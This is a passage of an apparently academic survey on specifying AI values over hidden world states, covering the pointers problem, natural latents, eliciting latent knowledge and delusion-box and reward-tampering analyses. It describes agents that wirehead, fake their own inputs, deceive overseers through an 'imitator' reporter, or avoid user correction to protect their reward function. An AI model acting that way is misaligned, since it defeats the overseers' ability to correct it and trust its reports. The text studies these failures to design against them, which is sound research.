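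One alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, assigns value to the computations a world runs instead of to its physical states. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to infra-Bayesianism, which uses sets of distributions as hypotheses. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning for situations where we can't assume that the environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

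The theory begins with a finite list of programs that have no input and print a result. For example, three programs that each print one bit have eight possible lists of results, and one of them, $y$, is correct. A hypothesis consists of a set of physical states and a set of joint distributions over lists and physical states. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about the results the physical world reveals. If the correct list is (1, 0, 1) and the world contains a lamp that shows only the first result, the physical state is compatible with the set $\alpha$ of all four lists that begin with 1. The first program is running in this world, and nothing shows that the other two are.

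The agent's goal is to minimize a loss function $L(y, \alpha)$, where $y$ is the correct results and $\alpha$ is the set of results that the world does not rule out. These inputs have the same format under every hypothesis, however different the physics.

A world may also give only partial evidence of a program's result. Suppose there is one program, and a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the program prints 1 and 0.2 if it prints 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the bridge transform gives a chance of at most 0.3 that the program isn't running. The agent must be uncertain about the program's result in a way that no single probability distribution expresses, because with an ordinary distribution the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

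To make an agent value diamonds, the designer chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, such as a theory of molecules. A future containing a diamond counts as real if the world is running the computation that applies the theory's laws to a state containing the diamond. If A runs that computation and A′ runs the one for glass, they can have different losses even though they print the same images. But a computer that completely simulated a diamond would also run the computation, so the simulated diamond would count as a diamond.

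Kosoy and Appel accept that there is no single correct theory of physics to choose. Two definitions of diamond may agree in our universe but differ in others. Their construction covers theories whose laws leave some outcomes undetermined, but they didn't know how to handle theories that assign probabilities to those outcomes.

In this theory, a hypothesis can show that a program is running but not that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal it. Since the agent plans for the worst case, its loss can never rise when a world runs more computations. For an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room, being in both must be at least as good as being in one, and being in neither must be the worst outcome. The destruction of everything is therefore always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering can never make things worse. Kosoy and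 Appel noted that people seem to have preferences that break this rule.

They argued that an AI following the rule would still usually act well, because it would rarely have to choose between destruction and something worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the rule the biggest limitation of the earlier theory and presents new definitions that remove it.

Kosoy and Appel's original theory had no regret bounds like the one for instrumental rewards. They also found no obvious physicalist version of AIXI. Their theory measures an agent's intelligence through its source code, and AIXI has no source code because no program can compute it.

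## The pointers problem

Every design with a fixed ontology needs someone to write the ontology down. People have one in their heads, and their values refer to the things in it, but nobody has written it out. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asked what these things correspond to in the world, or in a machine's model of it.

### Values defined inside a model

Wentworth models a person as a textbook agent that maximises expected utility. The agent has a causal model of the world, a network of variables $X$ in which each variable depends on its direct causes. It takes the action $a$ that maximises

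$$E[\,u(X) \mid do(a)\,] .$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that the agent takes the action itself, instead of merely learning that it happened. The agent observes only a few of the variables, such as the light reaching its eyes, and has to infer the rest, which are called latent variables. Trees, cars, atoms and other people's feelings are all latent in this sense, and so is most of what people value.

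Two intuitions about values seem hard to reconcile. The inputs to our values can't be complete physical states of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. But they can't be our own estimates of the world either, because someone who wants other people to be happy wants them to actually be happy, and may mistake a person in pain for a happy one if that person is smiling.

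Wentworth illustrates the problem with an AI that shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide happens in a country that the news rarely covers. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks this world as high as one without the genocide. In a few other worlds, the pictures include mass graves, mostly from news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person objects only to genocides that reach the news, and aim for worlds in which the killing stays hidden. Hibbard's agent, which lets present people look around a simulated future before they score it, could make the same mistake.

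Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited time. Real people can't foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, and their models may lack variables for some of them, as a premodern thinker's model lacked one for genetic engineering.

The agent also doesn't need to compute every variable. A computer program can represent an infinite list by storing a rule that produces any entry on request, which programmers call lazy evaluation. Wentworth thinks people's models of the world work the same way. Suppose utility is a sum $\sum_i f(X_i)$ over everyone alive, and the available actions affect only person 3. The agent can compare its actions by computing only $f(X_3)$. It can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger.

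So Wentworth lists three ways in which the latent variables can fail to provide an AI with a target:

- They may correspond to nothing in the AI's model or in the physical world. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and there may be no ghosts.
- The person may never estimate them, because of lazy evaluation.
- The person's observations may never settle them. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a happy life and never find out.

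Watching what people do doesn't fill these gaps, because an observer can't tell whether an agent cares about a hidden variable or only about the evidence for it. As with imperceptible rewards, replacing $u$ with its expected value changes none of the agent's choices.

The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. To the person, these latent variables seem to refer to real things, and some probably do. Trees, for example, form a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others. But an AI that uses the person's own model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, and a better model may not contain the variables that the person's utility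 function takes as inputs.

Steinhardt had warned that an AI with an inaccurate model of people could make wrong inferences about them. Wentworth considers the problem more severe, because a person's values depend on the model in their own head, even where that model is wrong. A designer can improve the AI's model but can't choose the person's.

### The person's utility with the person's beliefs

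Wentworth took the name of the problem from essays by Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI who also wrote *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Demski agreed with Wentworth's account of the problem but not with his remedy. He argued that an AI that adopts a person's utility function should also adopt their prior, because the person has no reason to want their goals pursued according to beliefs they don't share.

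His example is an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. A person who doesn't trust that belief won't trust the AI's plans either, even if its utility function is perfect. If the person does trust the AI's way of forming beliefs, an AI that started from the person's prior would come to trust it too, so using that prior loses nothing.

In the vault example, suppose the owner and the AI both assign utility 1 to keeping a diamond, 0 to keeping glass and 0.4 to selling the stone. After an image of a diamond appears, the AI thinks the stone is diamond with probability 4/5, and the owner thinks 1/5. The AI keeps the stone because it expects a utility of 0.8 from doing so. By the owner's beliefs, keeping it has an expected utility of only 0.2, which is less than the 0.4 from selling.

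Human beliefs are often badly wrong, and some readers had reacted badly to an earlier version of this idea. In response, Demski proposed using the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from any prior one could extract from their brains or behaviour. People regularly discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about good and bad ways to respond. He wanted the AI to learn those views, and doubted that designers could, or needed to, impose a general method for matching one model to another.

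Wentworth expected that a general method does exist, provided that it can fail openly. For ghosts it should return an error, and it should never return the wrong variable. He agreed that nobody has an obviously correct rule for what to do after an error, and that the best solution would still need the philosophical work Demski had in mind.

Kosoy found a puzzle in Demski's proposal. If the AI has the person's utility and prior, and the person already acts almost optimally by both, the AI seems to have no room to do better. She suggested that the AI has different channels for acting and observing. One of them can be access to a programmable computer, which in effect gives the AI more hypotheses than the person could consider. Her interpretation maps would then supply the utility of each hypothesis.

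### Naming a concept in English

One commenter asked why this is still a problem if advanced AI will understand English. Such a system would know what people mean by "happiness", and perhaps what a wiser version of them would want the word to refer to. The right variables in its model would then be the ones the English sentence refers to.

Wentworth replied that the AI also has to do what the person means. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in exchange for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may understand perfectly what the person has in mind and still deliver a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. So even if the right variables exist somewhere inside the AI, the designers must know which ones they are or have some other way to build a feedback signal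 on them.

The commenter thought that this merged two problems. An alien could agree with us completely about what human happiness is but not care about it, which the commenter proposed calling a motivation problem. In Wentworth's terms, the pointers problem is to specify what we mean well enough that someone could use the specification to get an AI to do it. Making an AI follow the specification is a separate problem. If the problems are separated this way, understanding English would solve the pointers problem only if the sentence determined everything the person cares about. Another commenter doubted that it would, since an AI's concept of a fusion generator might capture the most efficient way to achieve fusion but leave out the safety rules that are part of our concept.

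After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, another commenter argued that the matter had been settled in practice, because a robot running such a model will pass the butter on the table when asked, without anyone having defined "butter" mathematically. This is good evidence that trained models can identify ordinary referents. But the person asking can see whether the butter has arrived, so the example doesn't test cases where the person can't check the result, such as the hidden genocide and the unnoticed flaw in the generator.

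### Demski's variations

Demski (2021) separated five parts of the pointers problem in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* because readers differed on which part was the main one. He assumed throughout that strongly optimising an approximate measure of value usually goes wrong, which is known as Goodhart's law.

- **Amplified values.** People can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what it would mean for them to evaluate their values better. One proposal takes the answer a person would give with help from assistants who have similar help themselves. Another takes the winner of an idealised debate between AI systems that a person judges.
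- **Compressed pointers.** Designers can't write out all of human values, so they need to give the system a small amount of information from which it will learn the rest.
- **Identifiability.** Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem belongs here. Demski adds that even the standard theorems that recover a utility function from an agent's choices assume far more choices than anyone makes. Leonard Savage's theorem uses preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many nonsensical ones.
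- **Ontology mismatch.** An AI that knew a person's values exactly might still be unable to pursue them, because its own model doesn't contain the things they refer to. Demski took this to be Wentworth's main subject.
- **Wireheading and manipulation.** An AI that is still uncertain about human values may gain by changing them into something easier to satisfy.

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People speak of it as one underlying condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms. Many psychologists think that there is no such condition and that the symptoms reinforce one another. If people couldn't understand the psychologists' model and an AI used only that model, people would want to end depression, but the AI's model would have no variable for it.

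The AI shouldn't try to convince people that depression has gone, and it shouldn't fall back on their cruder model either. Wentworth's remedy is to translate between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that no good translation may exist, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the best of several bad ones. He prefers to ask what would satisfy the people the AI is helping. They can believe that its estimate of depression tracks the truth even if they can't follow its reasoning, as a patient can trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgment over their own. He proposes that the AI use whatever models people believe track the things they care about.

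The AI should be scored on how well its estimate correlates with the true value, as judged in the person's model. Scoring it on correlation with the person's own estimate would reward deception. Suppose half of all sealed stones are glass and an owner, judging by eye, always says "diamond". An AI that also always says "diamond" agrees with the owner every time but is right only half the time. An AI with a heat probe that is right 99% of the time agrees with the owner on only about half of the stones. An owner who knows how the probe works has good reason to prefer the second AI.

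Several readers saw no difficulty in the ghost example, since nobody has to make ghosts happy if there are none. Demski therefore reworked it, imagining a society whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of its ancestors, including its reasons for honesty and for not murdering relatives. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all their rules, drop every rule that ghosts had justified, or try to work out which rules they would have adopted anyway. They wouldn't trust their first reaction, so an AI couldn't simply predict that reaction and treat it as their values. One commenter thought such a society contrived, since most of a real person's motives would remain after they stopped believing in ghosts.

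### Attaching utility to events

Wentworth's agent, like Mennen's, has a utility function on complete states of a model. Demski had already questioned this in 2020, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He calls the usual picture "reductive utility", in which a world is a full physical configuration of the universe and utility is a computable function of worlds. If the world consists of quarks and people value beauty, the utility function has to contain a detector that finds beauty among quarks.

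His alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It begins with events, which are things the agent can think about, such as "the vault holds a diamond". The agent assigns each event a probability and a utility. No complete world has to exist underneath, because any event might allow further detail. The utilities have to fit together when an event splits into parts. If $A$ and $B$ can't both happen, then

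$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)} .$$

If "the vault holds a diamond" has utility 1 and probability 0.8, and "the vault holds glass" has utility 0 and probability 0.2, then "the vault holds one or the other" has utility 0.8. Statements about quarks get utilities in the same way as statements about diamonds, and neither kind has to be derived from the other. An agent that learned nuclear physics could keep the utility it had given to "the vault holds a diamond" while it worked out how that statement relates to statements about nuclei.

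The change also makes some uncomputable goals usable. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads a world's complete record can search for the day of the press, but it will never stop if there isn't one. An agent with utilities on events only needs a probability that it will eventually press the button. Suppose it starts with probability 1/2 for "never" and $2^{-(t+1)}$ for pressing on day $t$. The probability of an eventual press is then $1/(1+2^n)$ after $n$ days without one. The utility of its situation is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. Pressing at once is worth 10, so the agent presses the button.

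This doesn't rule out procrastination in general. Demski notes that if waiting brings some real benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while believing that it will eventually press it, without its beliefs ever becoming inconsistent.

In a review, Kosoy agreed that ontology is a real problem but thought that events were only a hint toward a solution. Someone would still have to specify the language in which the agent states events and how observations change their utilities, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. In the nuclear physics example, the unfinished step is relating diamonds to nuclei. She also considered it unnecessary to give up the utility function, because infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps one and still handles changes of ontology, although its rule that running more computations can never be worse is a serious drawback. She saw no clear need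 for uncomputable goals while computable ones are still poorly understood.

### When one agent's variables must appear in another's

Wentworth's expectation of a general correspondence requires a condition under which a variable in one model must have a counterpart in others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove such a condition in *Natural Latents* for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their models may explain these quantities by entirely different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$.

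The authors use two properties. A latent variable is a mediator if the observables are independent once its value is known:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\, P(x_2 \mid \lambda) .$$

The bias of a die is a mediator between many rolls, since any pattern the rolls have in common comes from the bias. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is redundant if each observable determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph if each patch shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable region of the gas determines the temperature almost exactly, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent.

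Their first theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ is a redundant variable. Given $\Lambda$, the observables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So $\Lambda'$ is constant given $\Lambda$, which means $\Lambda$ determines it.

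The theorem also holds approximately. Let $\varepsilon_{med}$ measure how far the observables are from being independent given $\Lambda$, and let $\varepsilon_{red}$ be the largest uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing one observable, both in bits. The uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once $\Lambda$ is known is then at most

$$\varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red} .$$

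The second theorem applies this to Alice and Bob. Suppose both their latents are mediators. Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant, and therefore natural. The "if" direction follows from the first theorem. For the converse, Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observable alone, which makes it redundant.

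### A coin and a stone

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Beforehand, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two batches are the observables, the bias is an exact mediator between them, and the majority in the first batch is the candidate redundant variable.

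The first batch determines this majority exactly. The second leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, almost all from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. A more careful count halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch contributes no error. Calculated directly, the uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

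In the vault example, the same quantities indicate which facts will carry over to other models. The stone is a diamond with probability 4/5 and glass with probability 1/5, which gives 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The two observables are either two camera images or two readings of a heat probe, where each reading has an independent 1/100 chance of being wrong.

| Observables | Uncertainty about "diamond or glass" after one observable | Most that can remain for someone who knows Bob's mediator |
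|---|---|---|
| two camera images | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits (no guarantee) |
| two probe readings | 0.07 bits | 0.14 bits |

With the probe, any variable of Bob's that explains why the readings agree must nearly determine whether the stone is diamond, even if Bob's model contains only nuclei and electrons. With the cameras, Bob's model can leave out the difference entirely. The theorem therefore does not help with programs A and A′, which print the same images forever.

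### Limits of the theorem

The guarantee is only that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists. It doesn't identify the function or which of Bob's many variables to apply it to. Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Natural latents don't always exist, either. An exact one exists only if each observable alone determines the same quantity and the observables are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

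A commenter on the work pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't even approximately determine, such as the happiness behind a smile. This is a limit for human values, because the theorem works best for things that several observations would each reveal.

The theorem's requirement of identical predictions can't be relaxed to a small Kullback-Leibler divergence in one direction. Suppose Alice's model generates two pictures of a million black or white pixels each as independent random noise. Bob's model is the same, except that with probability 1/1,000 the second picture is a copy of the first. By the divergence that de Blanc used, Bob's model approximates Alice's to within about 0.0014 bits. Bob's latent variable records the copied picture, if there is one. It is an exact mediator, and one picture leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it, so it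 is nearly natural. Alice's pictures are already independent, so her latent variable can be a constant. A constant leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about Bob's variable, whereas the theorem's bound would have been about 0.02 bits if the predictions had been identical. The example doesn't show that closeness in both directions would be too weak, because the divergence measured from Bob's distribution is roughly 1,000 bits. Wentworth and Lorell found a similar counterexample, in which one model mixes in a tiny probability of something else.

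An earlier version of the theory used a weaker form of redundancy, which only required the second observable to add no information about the latent once the first is known. A proof seemed to show that whenever a variable is natural in this weaker sense, some variable is natural in the stricter sense, up to a small error. The proof was later found to have a fatal flaw, and the question is still open.

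### Natural latents of shortest programs

AIXI's hypotheses are deterministic programs, which fit this framework awkwardly. Given the agent's actions, each program produces a single history, so its observables have no uncertainty and its only natural latent is a constant. The theorem needs stochastic programs, like Hibbard's, or the probabilities of the mixture as a whole.

A version for individual strings avoids this. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* describes a customer and a bartender who both reason by finding the shortest descriptions of their data. The customer points at someone else's unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender serves a drink that matches the customer's expectation. One example isn't enough to teach a category, so the two must already have been using nearly the same one.

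Let the data be strings $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, one for each drink they have seen. Each looks for a string $\Lambda$ that holds what the drinks have in common, to be combined with a separate string of details $\varphi_i$ for each drink. Two conditions replace the probabilistic ones:

- For mediation, $\Lambda$ together with all the details is about as short as any description of the whole data set that has this form.
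- For redundancy, $\Lambda$ together with $\varphi_i$ is about as short as any description of $x_i$ alone, for every $i$.

The first condition requires $\Lambda$ to include anything relevant to more than one drink, and the second allows it to include only what all the drinks share. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program converts either string into the other.

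With several kinds of drink, they first have to sort the drinks. If drinks of the same kind share compressible information and drinks of different kinds share none, both parties can connect every pair that shares information and will get the same groups. According to the post, real data rarely has such a clean structure. The method relies on background knowledge to remove the complications, and both parties must condition only on knowledge that they expect the other to have. They must also use the same universal machine and have already divided the world into drinks, which the post calls its most egregious simplification. Wentworth says this version does tolerate approximate agreement about the data.

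A designer defining utility over a mixture of programs could define "diamond" by the information that many samples of diamond share. This is attractive because each hypothesis that compresses the samples well would contain that information in some form. The designer would still have to choose the samples, and an agent that values a glass stone would need to see samples that distinguish glass from diamond.

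### A reporter that translates and one that imitates

ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge poses the pointers problem for a trained neural network. Its main example is a vault that contains a diamond and is monitored by cameras. A network called the predictor learns to predict what the cameras will show after a series of actions. If a thief has put a screen in front of the lens, the predictor's internal state may represent the theft even though the predicted video shows a diamond. Another component, the reporter, reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

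At least two reporters do well on these cases. One is a translator, which finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond and reports on that. The other is an imitator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, but in the case of the screen the translator answers "no" and the imitator answers "yes".

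The imitator has the same advantage as the rule "whatever people labelled as building a bridge" in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, since mistaken labels count against only the translator. Favouring short reporters doesn't reliably help either, because the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, while the imitator needs only a model of a person.

The second theorem implies that a translation exists if "the diamond is in the vault" is a natural latent over some pair of observables, the predictor's state mediates between those observables, and the person and predictor make the same predictions about them. But the imitator's answer is also a function of the predictor's state, so the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find the translation rather than the imitator. The screen also breaks the assumption of equal predictions, because a person who sees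 the video expects to find a diamond on opening the vault, and the predictor may not.

### Evidence that models share concepts

Whether natural latents matter in practice depends on how often different minds arrive at the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to be common. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest redundant variable, which suits a system that must work even when it loses some of its inputs.

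They offer three observations in support. First, babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before they hear the word. Second, neural networks appear to contain many components that people can interpret. Third, researchers can merge or graft parts of different networks, and "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, suggests that modern networks converge on similar internal representations.

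The first observation concerns creatures with similar brains. The second and third are weaker evidence about independent minds than they appear, because language models learn from human writing and merged models usually descend from the same base model. The most direct test is by Huh and colleagues, who compared which inputs different networks treat as similar. They found that better language models agree more closely with vision models, although the two kinds were trained on different kinds of data. The highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is a lot or a little. Agreement about similarity also doesn't provide a translation, since it doesn't identify which variable in one network corresponds to "diamond" in the other.

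None of these comparisons measures the mediation and redundancy of particular variables. Wentworth has discouraged direct applications to language models, saying that anyone who attempts one now is probably confused about the theory. He plans to finish more of the theory of agency first.

Critics have also questioned the examples from physics. One argues that even deriving temperature from the motion of particles involves choices by the observer, such as how to group the microscopic states, and that other observers could choose differently. The theorem addresses part of this objection. If two agents make the same predictions about the same two regions of gas, and their variables mediate between those regions, they will agree about temperature however they group the particles, but they still have to choose the regions.

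## Does state-based utility stop an agent from fooling its own senses?

Much of the case for defining utility over hidden states comes from the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. If utility depends on whether a diamond exists, rather than on whether the agent sees one, a fake image of a diamond adds no utility, so the agent seems to have no use for the box. This argument assumes that the utility function correctly identifies diamonds in the hidden states. It also leaves open whether the agent has any reason to keep its senses working.

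### Four agents with access to the box

Ring and Orseau worked out what four agents would do with a delusion box. The agents all plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility functions and how much weight they give to later steps.

| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement-learning | the latest reward | yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| goal-seeking | observations that satisfy a goal | yes, if faking them is quicker |
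| prediction-seeking | correct predictions of the next observation | yes, to make its observations predictable |
| knowledge-seeking | ruling out environment programs | not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be its probability that the environment contains a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if a box exists but it doesn't use it. A box set to the maximum reward pays 1 per step, so using it is worth more than $P$. To be generous to the alternative, assume that the agent earns the maximum honestly whenever there is no box. Not using the box is then worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

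$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r} .$$

The threshold is 2/3 if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% if it earns 0.9. It is below 1 whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, so an agent that explores enough to become nearly certain of the box will cross it. The agent also gives up nothing else, because the box can replace only the reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged.

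The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the utility. Suppose the real task takes 10 steps, and the agent assigns probability $P$ to the box being able to produce the required observations in 3. Using the box is then worth more than $P \times 2^{-3}$, and not using it is worth less than $2^{-10}$, so the agent will use the box even if $P$ is only $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. Unlike the reinforcement-learning agent, it has to replace its observations of the world, so it can no longer see what is happening there.

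The prediction-seeking agent makes roughly one error per bit of a program it learns. It makes fewer errors learning that some box exists than learning the particular world around the box. Once the agent thinks it more likely than not that a box exists, it programs the box to print an easy-to-predict sequence and stops observing the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimize the total weight of the programs that fit its history. Observations it writes itself can't rule out any program containing a box, but real observations can rule out nearly all of them. This is because programs containing a box all print whatever the agent tells the box to print. Ring and Orseau made this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, and they expected the learning version to behave similarly.

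Hibbard pointed out that these arguments are not complete proofs. He also wanted a remedy that would work for the many goals people might give an agent, whereas the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box only because of its very specialised goal.

### A reason to keep watching

Mennen wrote that his agent, whose utility depends on the environment program and the agent's actions, was in no danger of wireheading. The box changes percepts, and percepts affect this agent's utility only through the actions it takes in response, so a fake image of a diamond adds nothing to the score of any program. This removes the agent's reason to use the box but doesn't yet give it a reason to leave the box off.

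Hibbard's Proposition 3 addresses this question for his seven-step environment, where the agent earns 1 when its action equals the hidden variable $r$. If the agent gives probability $p$ to $r = 1$, its highest expected utility is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. With the box off, the agent always knows $r$, because $r$ copies a value it has just seen. With the box on, the agent sees only what it wrote and misses the 1% of steps on which the environment breaks its usual cycle.

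The agent's guess is right about 96% of the time after 7 unseen steps, about 72% after 70, and no more often than a coin toss after 700. The agent's own model predicts this decline, so the agent leaves the box off. In the other example, where the agent can see the variable, leaving the box on lowers the average utility from 0.875 to 0.5.

The proposition doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose argument concerns utility defined on observations. The agent's actions matter here because the agent learns from them that one action blocks its view. A utility function that ignored actions couldn't take this into account.

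Hibbard concluded that, in general, an agent maximising a model-based utility needs accurate estimates of the environment's variables, so it has to keep observing. He conceded an exception for deterministic environments, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything from then on and gains nothing from further observations. If the seven-step cycle never broke, the agent would score 1 with the box on or off, so its choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

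Indifference is risky if the model is wrong, because an agent that has adopted a single program sees no value in checking it. Hibbard's agent returns to learning at intervals, but only because of its training utility.

The lesson also depends on the agent having a decision that better information could change. In both of his examples, the agent has to match its action to a variable of the environment, so a better estimate is immediately useful. Suppose instead that utility is 1 if the stone in the vault is diamond and 0 otherwise, and that the agent gives diamond a probability of 4/5. A conclusive test would raise that probability to 1 in 4/5 of cases and lower it to 0 in the rest, so expected utility would still be 4/5. The heat probe from the earlier calculation was worth using only because the agent could sell the stone if it was glass.

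Once a state-based agent has no decisions left to make, it is indifferent between looking at the vault and taping over the camera lens, as long as the tape doesn't endanger the diamond. But the owner, who may be watching through the same camera, cares whether the lens is covered.

### Which programs contain a box?

Heinisch tried to prove this for universal agents in general. Her lemma is that an agent with a well-specified utility function doesn't choose to build a delusion box. She simplified the problem to a single action, available only in the last step, which builds a box in some programs and does something ordinary in others. She then assumed that the designer had identified the programs in which it builds a box and assigned the action a utility of 0 in them.

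With those zeros, only the ordinary programs can raise the action's score. For example, suppose the box programs have a total probability of 0.3, and the action is worth 0.9 in the ordinary ones. It then scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the agent takes it if the best alternative scores 0.5. So the agent may still end up in a box by accident, but it never acts in order to be deluded.

The proof depends mostly on this assumption, and Heinisch described how a designer might get it wrong. Suppose a designer writes down the observations and actions that go with rescuing a damsel in distress, and the agent finds it far easier to save a princess by playing *Super Mario*. The designer thought of one way to produce that history and overlooked a more likely one.

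Mennen's agent needs no list of delusion boxes if its utility function can identify the diamond in every program. This helps because a delusion box can take countless forms, from a strip of tape to a bug in a camera driver. But if the function counts a program's record of the camera image as the diamond, taping the lens scores as well as guarding the vault, and the agent tapes the lens. Mennen's claim therefore holds only if the utility function already solves the ontology identification problem.

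### Changing the score and changing what it sees

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) observed that Hibbard had shown only in specific cases how model-based utility solves the delusion box problem. They wanted to know under what conditions a design removes an agent's incentive to fool its own senses, however capable the agent becomes.

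In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains this program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program alone but feeds it false information about the world. The delusion box is an example of input tampering. State-based utility is relevant to input tampering, but it doesn't by itself protect the program that computes the utility.

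The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. A path shows only that such a reason is possible, so the method can prove that a design is free of an incentive but can't prove that an agent will tamper.

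The running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. Stepping on the user's tile corrects the program, and stepping on two other tiles changes the reward for a rock or a diamond. An ordinary reward maximiser uses those two tiles to make both objects rewarding and then collects both.

One remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, is for the agent to judge future states by the reward function it has now. How well this works depends on what the agent expects to do later:

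- If it expects to follow whatever reward function it has by then, it protects the current one. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- If it plans as though the current function would guide all its later choices, it has no reason to protect or change the function. It doesn't avoid the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, and these stay in view wherever it goes. Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function counts the fakes too.

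The remedies for this problem change what the reward depends on. A reward function defined on the whole history can exclude fakes if some fixed behaviour reliably does the task, because the function can reward only that behaviour. In the grid, it would reward one step up, some steps to the right and then a stop. But a designer who can write this function could usually program the behaviour directly.

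Hibbard's alternative makes the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about hidden states. The agent's first observations are unaltered, and it can remove the fakes later, so tracking where the real diamonds are helps a model predict observations well.

| Design | Reason to change the reward function | Reason to fake its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reward maximiser | possible | possible |
| current reward function, expecting later changes to affect its choices | only to preserve it | possible |
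| current reward function, ignoring later changes | none | possible |
| learning the intended reward from the user's data | only to learn more about it | possible |
| reward on the whole history | possible | none, for a suitable function |
| reward on beliefs, ignoring later changes to the model | possible | none, if the function reads the beliefs correctly |

A designer can combine rows, for instance by having the agent apply its current reward function to its beliefs and ignore later changes to both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither kind of tampering then helps the agent, given some assumptions. One assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

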